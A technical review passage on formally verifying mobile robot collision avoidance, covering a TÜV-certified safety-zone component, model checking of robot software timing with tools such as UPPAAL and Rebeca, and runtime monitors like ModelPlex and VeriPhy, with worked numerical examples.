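The team built a small demonstration vehicle that drove through a cluttered room and stopped when an obstacle entered its zone. This showed that the program works on a real vehicle, but Täubig and colleagues do not report how many runs or stops it made. Their measurements come from a simulator, where they could compare each zone with the area the simulated vehicle actually swept.

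For straight driving, one braking measurement made the zone up to 39% larger than necessary. Two measurements reduced the excess to 12%, and nine reduced it to 1%. The excess was larger in bends, at worst 62% with one measurement, 34% with two and 27% with nine. Extra measurements help less in bends because most of the excess there comes from the convex hull, which also fills in the inside of the curve. A vehicle turning sharply round a shelf may therefore stop even though it would have missed the shelf.

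With 2% errors in each wheel sensor, the buffer radius never exceeded 16 mm. The calculation took less than 0.3 milliseconds on a 2 GHz processor for outlines with fewer than ten corners. These results matter because the proof covers only safety, and a program that always returned a zone the size of the building would satisfy the same specification. However, the simulated vehicle always stayed on a circular path while braking, so the simulation did not test whether real vehicles do.

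### SIL 3 and the certificate

IEC 61508 is an international standard for safety functions that depend on electronics or software. It applied to mobile robots at the time because they had no more specific standard. The standard assigns each safety function a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4, according to how reliably it must work. The level determines how strictly developers must specify, review and test the software. Täubig and colleagues write that collision avoidance on driverless factory vehicles usually needs SIL 2. Light curtains that guard dangerous workplaces need SIL 3, and railway signalling often needs SIL 4.

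The certification company TÜV Süd issued two letters. In the first, it confirmed that the SAMS software, including the braking model, conforms to the software part of IEC 61508 for SIL 3, and that it had no safety objections to using the software to calculate safety zones. In the second, it accepted the use of Isabelle and the team's tool to verify other MISRA C programs up to SIL 3. Lüth's report dates the letters to September and October 2010 but was published in March 2010, so the correct year is presumably 2009.

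TÜV Süd accepted formal proof as the main evidence, and the team did not have to run functional tests on the proved functions. The reviewers asked why anyone should trust Isabelle. The team answered that every proof passes through a small logical core that people can check by hand. They also cited Isabelle's record of serious use, which they estimated at two million hours, an argument that developers more often make for compilers.

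The certificate covers only the software. Lüth explains that the team and TÜV Süd agreed early to leave out the hardware, since any manufacturer would change it before production and have to certify it again. A company that puts the SAMS code into a vehicle therefore still needs approval for the vehicle, but it gets a component whose design and assumptions outside experts have already examined.

### The eight assumptions

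Täubig and colleagues list the conditions under which their guarantee holds:

1. Obstacles do not move.
2. The vehicle keeps the same curve while it brakes.
3. The brakes remove energy at the same rate in bends as on a straight line, for the same kinetic energy. This rate does not fall as speed rises, grows no faster than the square of the speed, and is the same at every place and time.
4. The verification tools never prove anything false, and ideal whole and real numbers can stand in for the computer's numbers.
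5. The customer integrates the program correctly, and the compiler and hardware work.
6. The calculation finishes within the control cycle.
7. The true speed and turning rate always lie within the limits given to the program.
8. After the scanner has filtered out stray readings, its remaining errors stay within a known limit.

TÜV Süd accepted the physical assumptions for industrial sites. The first, that obstacles stay still, is the most restrictive, because people move. Täubig and colleagues justify it by industrial practice, which assumes that nobody will deliberately step in front of a vehicle. If people moved, the zone itself would still be correct, but it would not include the distance they cover while the vehicle brakes. To include that distance, the program would need a maximum speed for obstacles, like V in the formula for passive safety. Täubig and colleagues think a safety standard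 should set that value.

The third assumption fails on a wet patch unless the installer measured the braking distances on an equally slippery floor. DFKI's project flyer, *Sicherungskomponente für Autonome Mobile Serviceroboter*, lists load and wear among the things the zone adapts to. But while the robot drives, the program receives only its speed and turning rate. Unless other software updates the program's settings, the installer has to measure with the heaviest load and allow for worn brakes.

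The fourth assumption is strictly false, because computers round real numbers. Lüth and Walter give the example of a program that halves a positive number 10,000 times and uses an invalid memory address if the result is zero. Halving a positive real number never gives zero, so Isabelle can prove that the program is safe. On an actual computer, the number eventually becomes too small to store and is rounded to zero, so the program crashes.

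For SAMS, the team addressed this gap with tests. They ran each calculation again at higher precision, using typical, random and extreme inputs, and compared the results. They then set the permitted error at 0.1% of the zone's largest coordinate, or 1 mm per metre, and added it to the buffer radius. They also tested separately for numbers too large or too small for the computer to store. These tests are normal industrial practice, but they don't prove that the error can never exceed 0.1%.

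The guarantee also assumes, beyond the eight conditions, that the vehicle holds its speed and turning rate constant during the latency and then brakes. For the example robot from the hybrid-system proofs, driving at 1 m/s with an exact braking measurement at that speed, the SAMS zone extends about 0.55 m ahead. Mitsch and colleagues proved a distance of 0.60 m because their robot may speed up during the delay. If an obstacle is 0.58 m away, SAMS lets the robot continue, and a robot that accelerates at that moment will hit it.

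An integrator can solve this by giving SAMS an upper speed limit of 1.05 m/s, which extends the zone to at least 0.60 m. But someone has to notice the difference first, because both sets of proofs hold with or without this change.

### After the project

When the project ended, Leuze and DFKI were discussing a version for processors without floating-point arithmetic, and DFKI planned to publish the source code. By 2012, the code and the verification tool were available for download. DFKI also extended the method to three dimensions and applied for a patent. In a demonstration, the method calculated safety zones for the arms of Justin, a humanoid robot, as it clapped its hands.

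Täubig and colleagues name no commercial product that uses the certified code, and it is unclear whether any product ever used it. Similar functions have since reached the market. A press release on the German science news service idw describes an industrial robot controller for SIL 2 and SIL 3 that uses safety areas calculated in real time. Controls, Drives & Automation's *Heavy duty safety controller* describes a controller for driverless vehicles with TÜV-certified software blocks, for use up to SIL 3. These products show that industry wants certified software of this kind, but they are not evidence that it has adopted the SAMS code or its method of proof.

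## Model checking robot software and its timing

The distance formulas and the SAMS component both take the robot's reaction time as given. On a real robot, that time depends on several programs that run concurrently and exchange messages. Suppose the scanner reports every 100 ms, the planner runs every 50 ms and the brake program runs every 20 ms, all unsynchronized. If an obstacle appears just after a scan, it can take 100 ms until the next scan, another 50 ms until the planner runs and another 20 ms until the brake program runs. The robot can therefore take up to 170 ms to respond, even if each program finishes instantly, and at 1 m/s it travels 17 cm in that time. If a message is lost, or two programs wait for each other, the robot may not respond at all.

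Such faults are hard to find by testing because they may occur only when events happen in an unusual order. A model checker explores every order that its model allows. If a property fails, the checker can return a counterexample, a step-by-step run that ends in the failure.

### An autonomous wheel loader

In *Formal Verification of an Autonomous Wheel Loader by Model Checking*, Gu, Marinescu and colleagues studied an industrial prototype of a driverless vehicle that carries rocks from a stone pile to a crusher in a quarry. Separate units detect obstacles, plan the route, and steer and brake. The tasks on these units send each other data without waiting for a reply.

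The team described each task as a timed automaton, a diagram of states and transitions with clocks that limit when each transition can happen. One automaton, for example, waits for the loader's position and returns to its starting state if no position arrives in time. The model has 23 clocks and 12 automata, one of which represents a moving obstacle. The team checked it with UPPAAL, a model checker for timed automata.

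The model also includes the loader's two navigation algorithms, A* and the dipole flow field. A* plans a path around known obstacles, and the dipole flow field takes over when something moves nearby. It treats the loader and the obstacle somewhat like magnets that push each other away, while another force pulls the loader back towards its path.

UPPAAL's clocks take real values, but its other variables are whole numbers, so the team put the loader on a grid, where it moves from point to point along edges and diagonals. They also simplified the dipole algorithm so that the loader's next grid point depends only on whether the force in each direction exceeds a threshold.

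Each requirement is written as a query. A[] p means that p holds in every state of every run, much like [α]φ in differential dynamic logic, and E<> p means that some run reaches a state where p holds, like ⟨α⟩φ. The query p --> q means that whenever p holds, q eventually follows. All the queries in this table passed.

| Requirement | States explored | Time |
|---|---|---|
| The loader never touches the fixed obstacle | 8,780 | 0.5 s |
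| It always gets from the pile to the crusher, with only the fixed obstacle | 14,191 | 1.1 s |
| It always gets from the pile to the crusher, with a moving obstacle as well | 227,646 | 14.0 s |
| It is never at the same point as the moving obstacle | 125,941 | 6.3 s |
| If obstacle reports stop, it enters safety mode within 20 time units | 91 | 0.3 s |
| If a position message gets lost, it enters safety mode within 15 time units | 320 | 0.3 s |
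| It returns to the pile within 2,200 time units | 590,326 | 36.6 s |

The two results about lost data show what model checking is good at, because they cover the timing of several tasks at once. The team deliberately introduced both faults. They confirmed that each fault can occur in the model, because a query of the form p --> q is true even if p never happens.

The team's list of requirements gives the last deadline as 2,200 milliseconds, but no loader could cross a quarry and come back in 2.2 seconds. Anyone using that result would first have to establish how long a time unit is. The published table also has a query meant to check that the loader has a path whenever its main task is ready, but it is printed with A<> ("eventually") instead of A[] ("always"). As printed, the query is true from the start, because the main task is not yet ready. UPPAAL explored 8,780 states for it, as many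 as for the first requirement in the table above, so the team probably ran the correct query and misprinted it.

The loader never collides in any run of the model, but the moving obstacle follows the same preset path in every run. When Gu and colleagues let the obstacle move freely, UPPAAL found a collision. It also found a livelock, in which the loader keeps moving without making progress. The obstacle and the loader went back and forth along one line because no force pushed the loader sideways.

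A follow-up paper by Gu, Marinescu and colleagues, *Towards a Two-layer Framework for Verifying Autonomous Vehicles*, described the loader's motion with differential equations and switched to statistical model checking, which simulates random runs and estimates the probability that a property holds. The modeled motion is more realistic, but the search is no longer exhaustive.

### Replacing continuous motion with samples

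No algorithm can answer every question about a vehicle that drives along curves and makes decisions on the way. To keep the search exhaustive, Gu, Seceleanu and colleagues, in *Model Checking Collision Avoidance of Nonlinear Autonomous Vehicles*, replaced the vehicle's motion with a simpler, more conservative model in two steps.

One approach first replaces the vehicle's actual path with the straight segments it tries to follow. A real vehicle drifts off these segments, but an existing method can calculate the largest possible drift for many vehicles. The model also limits how far obstacles can drift from their planned paths. If the planned paths of the vehicle and an obstacle stay farther apart than the sum of the two drift limits, the two cannot touch.

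They then replaced continuous time with samples taken at most L/V apart, where V is the obstacles' maximum speed, so an obstacle moves no further than L between samples. To cross the vehicle's path without being within L of it at any sample, an obstacle would have to move more than 2L between two samples. A model checker that checks only the samples therefore cannot miss a crossing.

The published proof has a small gap. It assumes that an obstacle can come within L between samples only by crossing the path, but an obstacle can also do so by passing the outside of a corner. If L is 1 m and the obstacle moves 1 m between samples, it can pass 0.90 m from the corner even though it is 1.03 m away at both samples. In the worst case, it comes as close as 0.87 m. Requiring 1.12 m at each sample instead of 1 m would close the gap, while sampling ten times as often would reduce the worst-case shortfall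 to about a millimetre. With a correction like the larger distance, the replacement is sound, which means that if the sampled model has no collision, neither does the vehicle.

The checker can raise false alarms, because it reports a collision whenever the planned path comes within L of an obstacle, even if the actual vehicle would have missed it. The result also depends on the calculated drift being correct and on obstacles behaving as they do in the model. Modeled obstacles keep the same heading and acceleration for several samples at a time, and they never first appear too close for the vehicle to avoid.

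In return, Gu and colleagues could check a C program of the dipole algorithm instead of the simplified version from the first study. UPPAAL called the program as it explored the model. At first, the algorithm failed in every scenario, and the counterexamples showed two problems. With a slow obstacle, the forces sometimes pulled the vehicle towards it. When the two met head-on, the vehicle repeatedly backed away, turned round and met the obstacle again, until it was trapped at the edge of the map and the obstacle hit it. This was the livelock from the earlier study. The team reversed the force in the first case and added a slight turn in the second.

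The improved algorithm passed every scenario with one moving obstacle, but the robot still collided when there were two. The number of states also grew quickly, a problem known as state explosion. With one obstacle at one speed, UPPAAL explored about 548,000 states in 2.7 seconds. Allowing three speeds increased these figures to 12.3 million states and a minute, even though the journey was shorter.

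With two obstacles, UPPAAL found the collision in 7.6 seconds, but it needed 43 minutes and 227 million states to prove that the vehicle always reaches its destination. The proof took longer because it required a full search, whereas a checker can stop at the first failure. The model lets the vehicle drive on after a collision, so the proof that it arrives means little without the collision result.

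### Five robots on ROS 2

ROS 2 is a widely used framework in which a robot's software consists of separate programs, called nodes, that exchange messages. *Modelling and Model-Checking a ROS2 Multi-Robot System using Timed Rebeca* (Trinh, Sirjani and colleagues, 2025) models five robots that cross each other's paths. In the modelling language Timed Rebeca, each component has a queue of messages and handles them one at a time, which closely matches how ROS 2 nodes work. The sender can specify a delay before a message arrives.

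The model divides the floor into a 50 by 50 grid of cells, each 25.5 cm wide, and allows eight headings, 45° apart. A robot jumps from one cell to the next after the time it would take to drive there. At 0.5 m/s, this is 0.51 seconds, or 0.72 seconds for a diagonal move. The simulated laser has one beam every 2°. With a beam every 3°, it missed some nearby objects.

Two rules limit how coarse these steps can be. Each jump must be shorter than the robot, or two robots could pass through each other between one position and the next. The robots are 40 cm long and the longest jump is 36 cm, so the grid meets this rule. A robot must also take more than two scan periods to reach the next cell. With a scan every 100 ms, this limits its speed to 1.275 m/s.

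If something blocks a robot for too long, it backs off in a random direction and asks for a new path. The team checked that no two robots collide, that all reach their goals, and that they never get stuck waiting for each other. The team also wrote a ROS 2 program with the same behaviour and ran five simulations for each group of settings.

| Settings | Model checker | States explored | Simulations that failed |
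|---|---|---|---|
| Three cases with mixed speeds from 0.3 to 0.9 m/s, scan every 100 ms | No failure | 15,747 to 20,554 | 0 of 15 |
| All robots at 0.9 m/s, scan every 140 ms | Collision | 3,074 | 3 of 5 |
| All robots at 0.5 m/s with equal waiting times, scan every 100 ms | Collision | 6,816 | 2 of 5 |
| Mixed speeds from 0.6 to 1.0 m/s, scan every 140 ms | Collision | 1,740 | 5 of 5 |

The case with all robots at 0.5 m/s is the most useful because that speed is well within the limit and a single simulation would probably have shown nothing wrong. If 40% of runs fail, five runs in a row will all still succeed about 8% of the time. Trinh and colleagues found that small differences between robots reduce the risk, because identical robots tend to repeat the same moves and get in each other's way again.

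The state counts are small for five robots, partly because each case fixes the map, starting points, goals and speeds. A pass therefore covers only that arrangement. The published model also gives robots and messages priorities that determine the order of some simultaneous events. This reduces the number of states, but a real network may deliver those messages in a different order.

The comparison with simulation is also not fully independent, because the same team translated the model into the program by hand and the program generates its own laser data. Agreement between the model and the program suggests that the grid did not hide any faults, but it is weak evidence about real robots. For example, in one of the cases without failures, a robot driving at 0.9 m/s stops when an obstacle is within 0.3 m, but the example robot from the distance proofs needs 0.4 m just to brake from that speed.

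### Generating the code and the model from one design

Translating by hand can introduce errors and must be repeated whenever the design changes. In *Formal design, verification and implementation of robotic controller software*, Li, Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) avoid manual translation by using RoboChart, a graphical language for state machines. An engineer draws the controller once, and a tool generates both C++ code and a mathematical model that the model checker FDR can analyse.

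A small robot was designed to explore a room, avoid obstacles and stop on command. Whenever it meets an obstacle, it reads its odometer, which measures the distance driven. If two readings are nearly the same, the robot is stuck and should reverse.

FDR found faults in earlier versions of this design. The robot could keep asking for odometer readings forever and never reverse or obey the stop command. It could also turn before taking a reading and then base its decision on an old or unset value. The corrected design takes a reading as soon as the robot meets an obstacle. Each property took a couple of seconds to check on a desktop computer.

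The generated code ran in a simulator and on two kinds of physical robot, after Li and colleagues added code specific to each robot's sensors and motors. Nobody has proved that the code generator is correct. Instead, the team recorded which states and events occurred during runs and used FDR to confirm that the model allows them. The generator supports only one controller with one main state machine, so it cannot yet generate code for the wheel loader's parallel tasks.

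RoboChart models the robot's software but not its physics. Verification showed that the controller responds to an obstacle by commanding a turn or a reverse. Whether the robot turns far enough depends on a turning time that the team adjusted separately for the simulator and each robot.

### A model checker that plans the robot's route

In the studies so far, engineers used a model checker before the robot drove. In *Real-Time Model Checking for Closed-Loop Robot Reactive Planning*, Chandler, Porr and colleagues (2025) ran one on the robot to choose its next few moves. Other researchers had earlier tried this with the standard model checker SPIN, which took about three seconds per plan. Checking took only 20 milliseconds of that, and the rest was spent preparing the model and exchanging data. Chandler and colleagues therefore wrote their own small checker.

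The model has just 15 states, one for each place the robot could reach with a few turns and straight stretches. When an obstacle appears ahead, the robot uses its laser data to mark which states are safe and which lead to open space. The checker then tests the claim that no safe sequence of moves leads to open space. If the claim is false, the counterexample is such a sequence, and the robot follows it. It might turn once and drive on, turn round completely, or turn, drive a short way and turn again.

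The robot used a Raspberry Pi 3, a cheap single-board computer, and never took more than 22 milliseconds to plan. The team compared it with a simple controller that reacts to one obstacle at a time. In 45 runs each from inside a dead end, the planning robot had no collisions and the simple controller had three. This difference could easily be luck, because if both were equally likely to collide, the simple controller would have all three collisions about 12% of the time. In two five-minute runs each around a small arena, the simple controller collided six times and spent 168 seconds in the dead end. The planning robot had no collisions and took 12 seconds to leave the dead end.

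Chandler and colleagues also give informal proofs that the robot never keeps alternating between left and right turns in a corner, and that no obstacle enters a safe zone around it while it drives straight. The second proof assumes that the robot does not drift sideways, but in trial runs it veered strongly to the right. The method works only for stationary obstacles, and the robot has no destination and can still get caught in other kinds of loop. The study is evidence that model checking can be fast enough to control a small robot, but a comparison with a stronger planner would better show whether the robot benefits from it.

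### Choosing between model checking and theorem proving

The choice depends mainly on what could go wrong.

| Question | Method | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| How much room does a robot need to stop, for any speed and any brakes? | Theorem proving | The answer is a formula, and a model checker normally needs fixed numbers |
| Does the brake command always arrive in time, even if a message gets lost? | Model checking | The answer depends on clocks and on the order of events |
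| Can two robots block each other forever at a crossing? | Model checking | A counterexample shows exactly how it happens |
| Is a rule safe for any number of obstacles? | Theorem proving | Each model that a checker explores has a fixed number |
| Does a C function calculate the right area? | Theorem proving | The inputs can take far too many values to try them all |

Model checking is a sensible first step while the design is still changing. An engineer can see from a counterexample what to fix, whereas a failed proof may only mean that someone chose the wrong invariant.

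Engineers can also combine the two methods. If a model checker shows that the brake command always arrives within 170 ms, as in the example at the start of this section, an engineer can add any delay in the brakes themselves and use the total as the reaction time ε in the distance formula. For the example robot, the distance required for passive safety then rises from 1.70 m to 2.21 m.

### Signs of a misleading result

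A property can pass model checking only because the model leaves out the situation in which it would fail. This often happens when the grid is too coarse. For example, two 40 cm robots facing each other in neighbouring 50 cm cells can swap places in one step without overlapping in the model. A simple test is to run the check again with smaller cells. If the result changes, the first grid was too coarse.

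If a model omits something important, a finer grid does not help. *Software for Safe Mobile Robots with ROS 2 and Rebeca* (Sharovarskyi, 2020) verified a path-planning robot modeled as a single moving point. In a physics simulator, the robot hit obstacles because its planned path left no room for its body. Sudden changes of speed also made it roll over, which the model could not represent.

A result for one robot may not hold for two. For example, the improved dipole algorithm passed with one moving obstacle but failed when a second was added. Sharovarskyi could not check two path-planning robots together because there were too many states, so he replaced one with a robot that follows a fixed path and ignores its surroundings. He argued that this preserves the main idea, because the other robot still has to avoid something that moves. But it excludes the case in which both robots change course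 in response to each other, which is how standoffs arise. A result described as "multi-robot" may therefore involve only one robot that makes decisions.

It also helps to put a known fault into the model, for example by removing the stop command, and see whether the checker finds it. If it doesn't, the model probably never reaches a situation where the robot needs to stop.

Finally, the model may no longer match the code. Programmers adjust speeds, waiting times and message rates long after verification, and each change can make the result out of date. An engineer can compare the dates and settings of the model and the code, then check recorded runs against the model, as Li and colleagues did. If a recording contains a sequence of events that the model does not allow, nobody should rely on the result until someone has found out whether the model or the code is wrong.

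## Monitoring the running robot against its model

A runtime monitor compares the robot's behavior with the verified model several times a second while the robot is moving, so the robot can brake as soon as the monitor detects a mismatch. Comparing a recorded drive with the model reveals a mismatch only after the drive is over. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) shows how to derive a runtime monitor automatically from a verified model, along with a proof that the monitor is correct.

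### Comparing two successive readings

The simplest monitor checks only the safety property itself, so it detects a violation too late to prevent it. Mitsch and Platzer illustrate this with a water tank whose controller sets the inflow at least once every ε seconds. If the tank holds m litres and contains x, it cannot overflow before the next decision as long as the flow is at most (m − x)/ε. Suppose the tank holds 10 litres and contains 9.5, and the controller runs once a second and chooses a flow of 1 litre per second. A monitor that checks only the water level raises the alarm after the tank has overflowed, whereas one that checks the flow rejects the command while there is still room for half a litre.

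ModelPlex therefore compares two successive states. For a robot, a state consists of values such as its position, speed and chosen acceleration. The monitor has to establish that at least one run of the model leads from the first state to the second, which differential dynamic logic expresses as

⟨model⟩(x = x⁺)

Here x stands for the earlier values and x⁺ for the later ones. A robot could not evaluate this formula while driving, because the model contains loops, open choices and differential equations. KeYmaera X therefore reduces the formula in advance to an ordinary arithmetic test on x and x⁺, and proves that the original formula is true whenever the test passes. While driving, the robot only has to insert its readings into the test.

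Mitsch and Platzer derive three kinds of monitor in this way.

| Monitor | What it compares | Response if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Controller monitor | The new command with those that the verified controller could have chosen | A fallback command, already proved safe, replaces the new one |
| Model monitor | The latest readings with what the model could have produced from the previous ones | The robot starts its fallback action, because the proof may no longer apply |
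| Prediction monitor | The new command with the worst that could happen before the next check, if the motion departs from the model by up to a stated amount | The fallback command replaces the new one while there is still room |

The model monitor can only detect a departure from the model after it has happened, and by then the robot may be unsafe. The prediction monitor allows for departures in advance, but an engineer has to specify how large they can be. Without that limit, no monitor can guarantee safety, though braking is still the best response available.

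### The monitor for obstacle avoidance

Mitsch and colleagues used ModelPlex to derive a five-part controller monitor from their model for passive safety. A plus sign marks a value after the controller has decided.

| Part | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Obstacle | ‖v⁺‖ ≤ V, so the obstacle's measured speed is within the assumed maximum |
| Dynamics | s ≥ 0, ε ≥ 0 and t⁺ = 0, so the robot is not reversing and the controller has restarted the clock that limits the reaction time |
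| Braking | a⁺ = −b, and nothing else changes |
| Stopped | s = 0, a⁺ = 0 and ω⁺ = 0, and nothing else changes |
| Acceleration | a⁺ = A, r⁺ ≠ 0, ω⁺r⁺ = s, and the obstacle is farther away than the distance for passive safety |

A command passes if it meets both the obstacle and dynamics requirements and at least one of the other three. The controller must not change the robot's recorded position, heading or speed, since those change only when the robot moves. A program that accidentally overwrites its speed reading therefore fails the check.

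Suppose the example robot is driving at 1 m/s on a curve of radius 100 m, which is almost straight. A person 2 m ahead is walking towards it at 0.8 m/s. Because of a fault, the controller commands full acceleration at each decision, which it makes every 0.05 seconds.

| Decision | Robot's speed | Distance to the person | Distance required | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 m/s | 2.00 m | 1.70 m | Accepted |
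| 2 | 1.05 m/s | 1.91 m | 1.81 m | Accepted |
| 3 | 1.10 m/s | 1.82 m | 1.92 m | Rejected |

The first command passes because the person is slower than the assumed maximum of 1 m/s, the distance is sufficient, and a turning rate of 0.01 radians per second fits the speed and the curve. The third command fails the distance test, and the other two options don't apply because the robot is neither braking nor standing still. The robot therefore brakes fully. It stops after 1.1 seconds and about 0.61 m, while the person walks 0.88 m, which leaves 33 cm between them.

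This monitor would not suit most real controllers because it accepts only full braking, full acceleration and standing still. A robot that tried to hold a steady speed would have to brake hard. An engineer could avoid this by deriving the monitor from the more flexible model for Theorem 5. The printed monitor also doesn't test for the maximum turning rate Ω, which the model's controller has to respect. This probably doesn't affect safety, because the proof encloses the robot in a square large enough for any curve, but an implementer should add the test.

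### Compiling the monitor to machine code

The monitor is still a formula about real numbers, and a programmer could make a mistake when turning it into code. *VeriPhy* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2018) automated this step too. The tool takes a model verified in KeYmaera X and generates a program that supervises a separate controller, which does not need to be verified. In each cycle, the program gets a command from the controller and substitutes a fallback if the command fails the controller monitor. It then sends the resulting command to the motors, takes new sensor readings and uses a second monitor, called the plant monitor, to check whether the physical motion fits the model.

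VeriPhy uses three theorem provers to cover the steps from the model to the machine code. KeYmaera X proves that the supervised system is safe. A proof in Isabelle justifies replacing real numbers with 32-bit integers. The program calculates a lower and an upper bound for each value and rounds them outwards, so the true value always lies between them. If the bounds leave it unclear whether a command is safe, the program uses the fallback. HOL4 covers the translation into machine code by CakeML, a programming language with a verified compiler. The SAMS team had relied on tests for rounding errors and had assumed that the compiler worked, whereas VeriPhy has proofs for both.

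The proofs don't cover the sensor and motor drivers, the programs that solve real arithmetic, or the definitions that the team translated by hand from Isabelle to HOL4, so the guarantee depends on these being correct. It also requires that the unverified controller cannot overwrite the monitor's memory.

### Tests on a small robot

Bohrer and colleagues tried VeriPhy on a GoPiGo3, a two-motor robot built around a Raspberry Pi, with a laser that measures the distance ahead. The robot's top speed V is 25 cm/s, and it stops within about 2.5 cm. The model treats stopping as instantaneous and adds the stopping distance as a margin. Each control cycle takes 180 to 220 milliseconds, mostly because the sensor's driver is slow. The robot may drive only if the distance d to the obstacle is at least εV, which is 5.5 cm for a reaction time ε of 220 milliseconds.

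In each test, the robot started 75 cm from an obstacle and drove straight towards it at a chosen speed between 10 and 25 cm/s. The team used a correct controller and a faulty one that jumped to top speed near the obstacle. With the faulty controller, the fallback took over about 4.6 cm from the obstacle and the robot stopped about 2.6 cm away. The fallback can take over below the 5.5 cm threshold because the robot may travel several centimetres between checks. The correct controller never triggered the controller monitor. The robot also stopped in time when an obstacle moved towards it, and followed one that moved away.

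The plant monitor does not compare the robot's position with an exact prediction, because small sensor errors would then cause constant alarms. It requires only that the next reading arrives within time ε and that

d⁺ ≥ v(ε − t⁺)

where t⁺ is the time since the last decision. This means the robot must have enough room to keep driving at speed v until the reaction time is over. At top speed, a reading after 0.2 seconds passes if the obstacle is at least 0.5 cm away. If someone pushes a box from 40 cm to 10 cm in front of the robot, the readings still pass, and the controller monitor decides whether the robot may continue.

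When the plant monitor fails, the program leaves its control loop and runs unverified recovery code. The team simulated this with large disturbances and with a deliberately disruptive obstacle. They write that braking kept the simulated robot safe, but they label these runs in their plot as collisions caused by the environment. Both could be true if the obstacle hit the robot after it had stopped.

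These tests are good evidence that the generated code runs on cheap hardware and stops a faulty controller. They are weaker evidence of how often a monitor would interrupt a working robot, because the team plots only four runs on the real robot and gives no overall count of interventions. The robot also drove slowly in a straight line, which a very simple model describes accurately.

### A car on curved roads

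The 2019 work on waypoint following used VeriPhy for a vehicle that accelerates and steers, but only in the driving simulator AirSim. Its controller monitor first checks that the chosen curve reaches the next waypoint, within the fixed tolerance. It then checks that the chosen acceleration leaves enough distance to meet the speed limit at the waypoint. Suppose a car drives straight at 10 m/s towards a waypoint with a limit of 5 m/s, can brake at 5 m/s², and decides every 0.1 seconds. With a tolerance of 1 m, it may hold its speed for another cycle if the waypoint is at least 9.5 m away. On a curve of radius 10 m it needs about 11.3 m, because the inside of the curve is a shorter route.

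Bohrer and colleagues compared controllers that steer smoothly with one that always steers fully left or fully right, and with amateur human drivers. The table shows the average speed and how often the plant monitor failed.

| Driver | Rectangle | Tight turns | Wide curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth steering, slowest version | 8% at 6.3 m/s | 4% at 4.0 m/s | 66% at 29.5 m/s |
| Smooth steering, fastest version | 14% at 12.6 m/s | 11% at 4.7 m/s | 66% at 29.5 m/s |
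| Full left or full right | 37% at 4.3 m/s | 19% at 3.8 m/s | Did not finish |
| Human | 41% at 9.9 m/s | 21% at 9.7 m/s | 48% at 28.9 m/s |

The controller monitor raised alarms far less often, between 0.1% and 4.7% of the time, so most alarms were about the car's motion and not about unsafe commands. The simulator's physics is more complicated than the model's arcs and lines, and the difference grew when a driver steered roughly or drifted from the path at high speed. Mitsch and Platzer take frequent violations as a sign that the model needs revising, which seems right for the wide curves.

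Bohrer and colleagues write that the car brakes in response to a plant alarm and then returns to normal control. But a car that braked as hard as possible two thirds of the time could hardly average 29.5 m/s. In those runs, the monitor probably recorded many failures without making the car brake. If so, the absence of safety violations is partly evidence about the controllers and the simulator, and weaker evidence of how well the fallback works.

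In 2019 the team was preparing to use the same monitor on a physical robot. *Verified Execution for Differential Dynamic Logic*, a later summary of the project, reports that follow-up work used constructive hybrid games to make verified execution more robust and to support more kinds of model. In these games, a proof that the controller can win also gives a strategy that a program can execute. Ishii's 2026 test on Autoware used control software from an actual driving platform, but the vehicle was again simulated.

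### Checking assumptions about others

A monitor can also check a single assumption about the robot's surroundings. Aniculaesei, Arnsberger and colleagues (2016) did this for a simulated delivery robot in *Towards the Verification of Safety-critical Autonomous Systems in Dynamic Environments*. They first used UPPAAL to verify that the robot is passively safe if no obstacle exceeds an assumed top speed. The robot brakes at roughly the distance needed for passive safety, plus a buffer the team chose by experiment to cover delays.

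While the robot drives, a monitor compares the obstacles' speeds with the assumed maximum, which was 0.2 m/s in all the tests. If an obstacle within a set radius moves faster, the robot brakes immediately instead of waiting until it reaches the usual braking distance. An obstacle at 0.25 m/s comes 5 cm closer than planned for every second the robot spends braking, so braking early can make up for the wrong assumption. A larger radius gives the robot more time but also makes it stop for fast obstacles that would never have come near it.

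However, the robot can measure only an obstacle's current speed, but the proof depends on the obstacle's top speed. In the earlier example, the robot begins to brake from 1.10 m/s when the person is 1.82 m away. If the person starts running at 1.5 m/s at that moment, the obstacle part of the monitor fails at the next reading. The robot is already braking as hard as it can, but it is still moving at about 0.27 m/s when they collide.

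*A Formally Verified Checker of the Safe Distance Traffic Rules* (Rizaldi and Immler, 2026, current edition of an older work) provides a checker, verified in Isabelle, for cars in one lane. The Vienna Convention on Road Traffic requires a safe distance but doesn't define it precisely. Rizaldi and Immler define it as a distance at which the cars do not collide if both brake as hard as they can.

Two cases are easy to check. The distance is safe if the rear car can stop before the point where the front car is now, and unsafe if the rear car would stop level with or beyond the front car's stopping point. Otherwise, the checker has to determine whether the cars would meet while both are still braking.

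The original proof for Responsibility-Sensitive Safety overlooked collisions that happen while both cars are still braking. Suppose the rear car drives at 20 m/s and brakes at 8 m/s², while the front car drives at 10 m/s and brakes at 2 m/s². Each needs 25 m to stop, so if they start 5 m apart, their stopping points are also 5 m apart. But the rear car hits the front car after about 0.6 seconds. The initial gap must exceed 8.33 m to avoid this collision.

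Rizaldi and Immler also verified a version that allows for the driver's reaction time. They suggest that manufacturers could use the definition as a specification and cars could use it to check planned paths while driving. Unlike ModelPlex, the checker does not provide a fallback command. Its result also depends on how hard the front car can brake, which the car behind usually has to estimate.

### Missed obstacles, weak brakes and unsafe stops

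A monitor uses the same sensor readings as the controller, so it can miss the same obstacles. The GoPiGo3's laser detected obstacles only about 94% of the time. The plant monitor checks that the measured distance is at least a minimum, so a missed obstacle, which reads as extra free space, raises no alarm. If the laser misses a box 5 cm away while the robot is at top speed, the robot may travel up to 5.5 cm before the next reading. VeriPhy's theorem does not cover this case because it assumes that the sensor readings are correct. A second, independent sensor would help, but a more thorough proof of the monitor would not.

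Brakes are difficult to monitor because their strength shows only when the robot uses them. Suppose the example robot drives onto a wet floor where its brakes work at half strength. While it accelerates or coasts, its motion may fit the model. When it brakes from 1.10 m/s with the walking person 1.82 m away, in the first 0.05 seconds its speed falls by 2.5 cm/s instead of 5 cm/s. A model monitor could detect the difference, but its fallback is to apply the same weak brakes, so the robot hits the person at about 0.54 m/s. To prevent this, the engineer has to include weak brakes in the model, as Theorem 7 does, or test the brakes before each trip.

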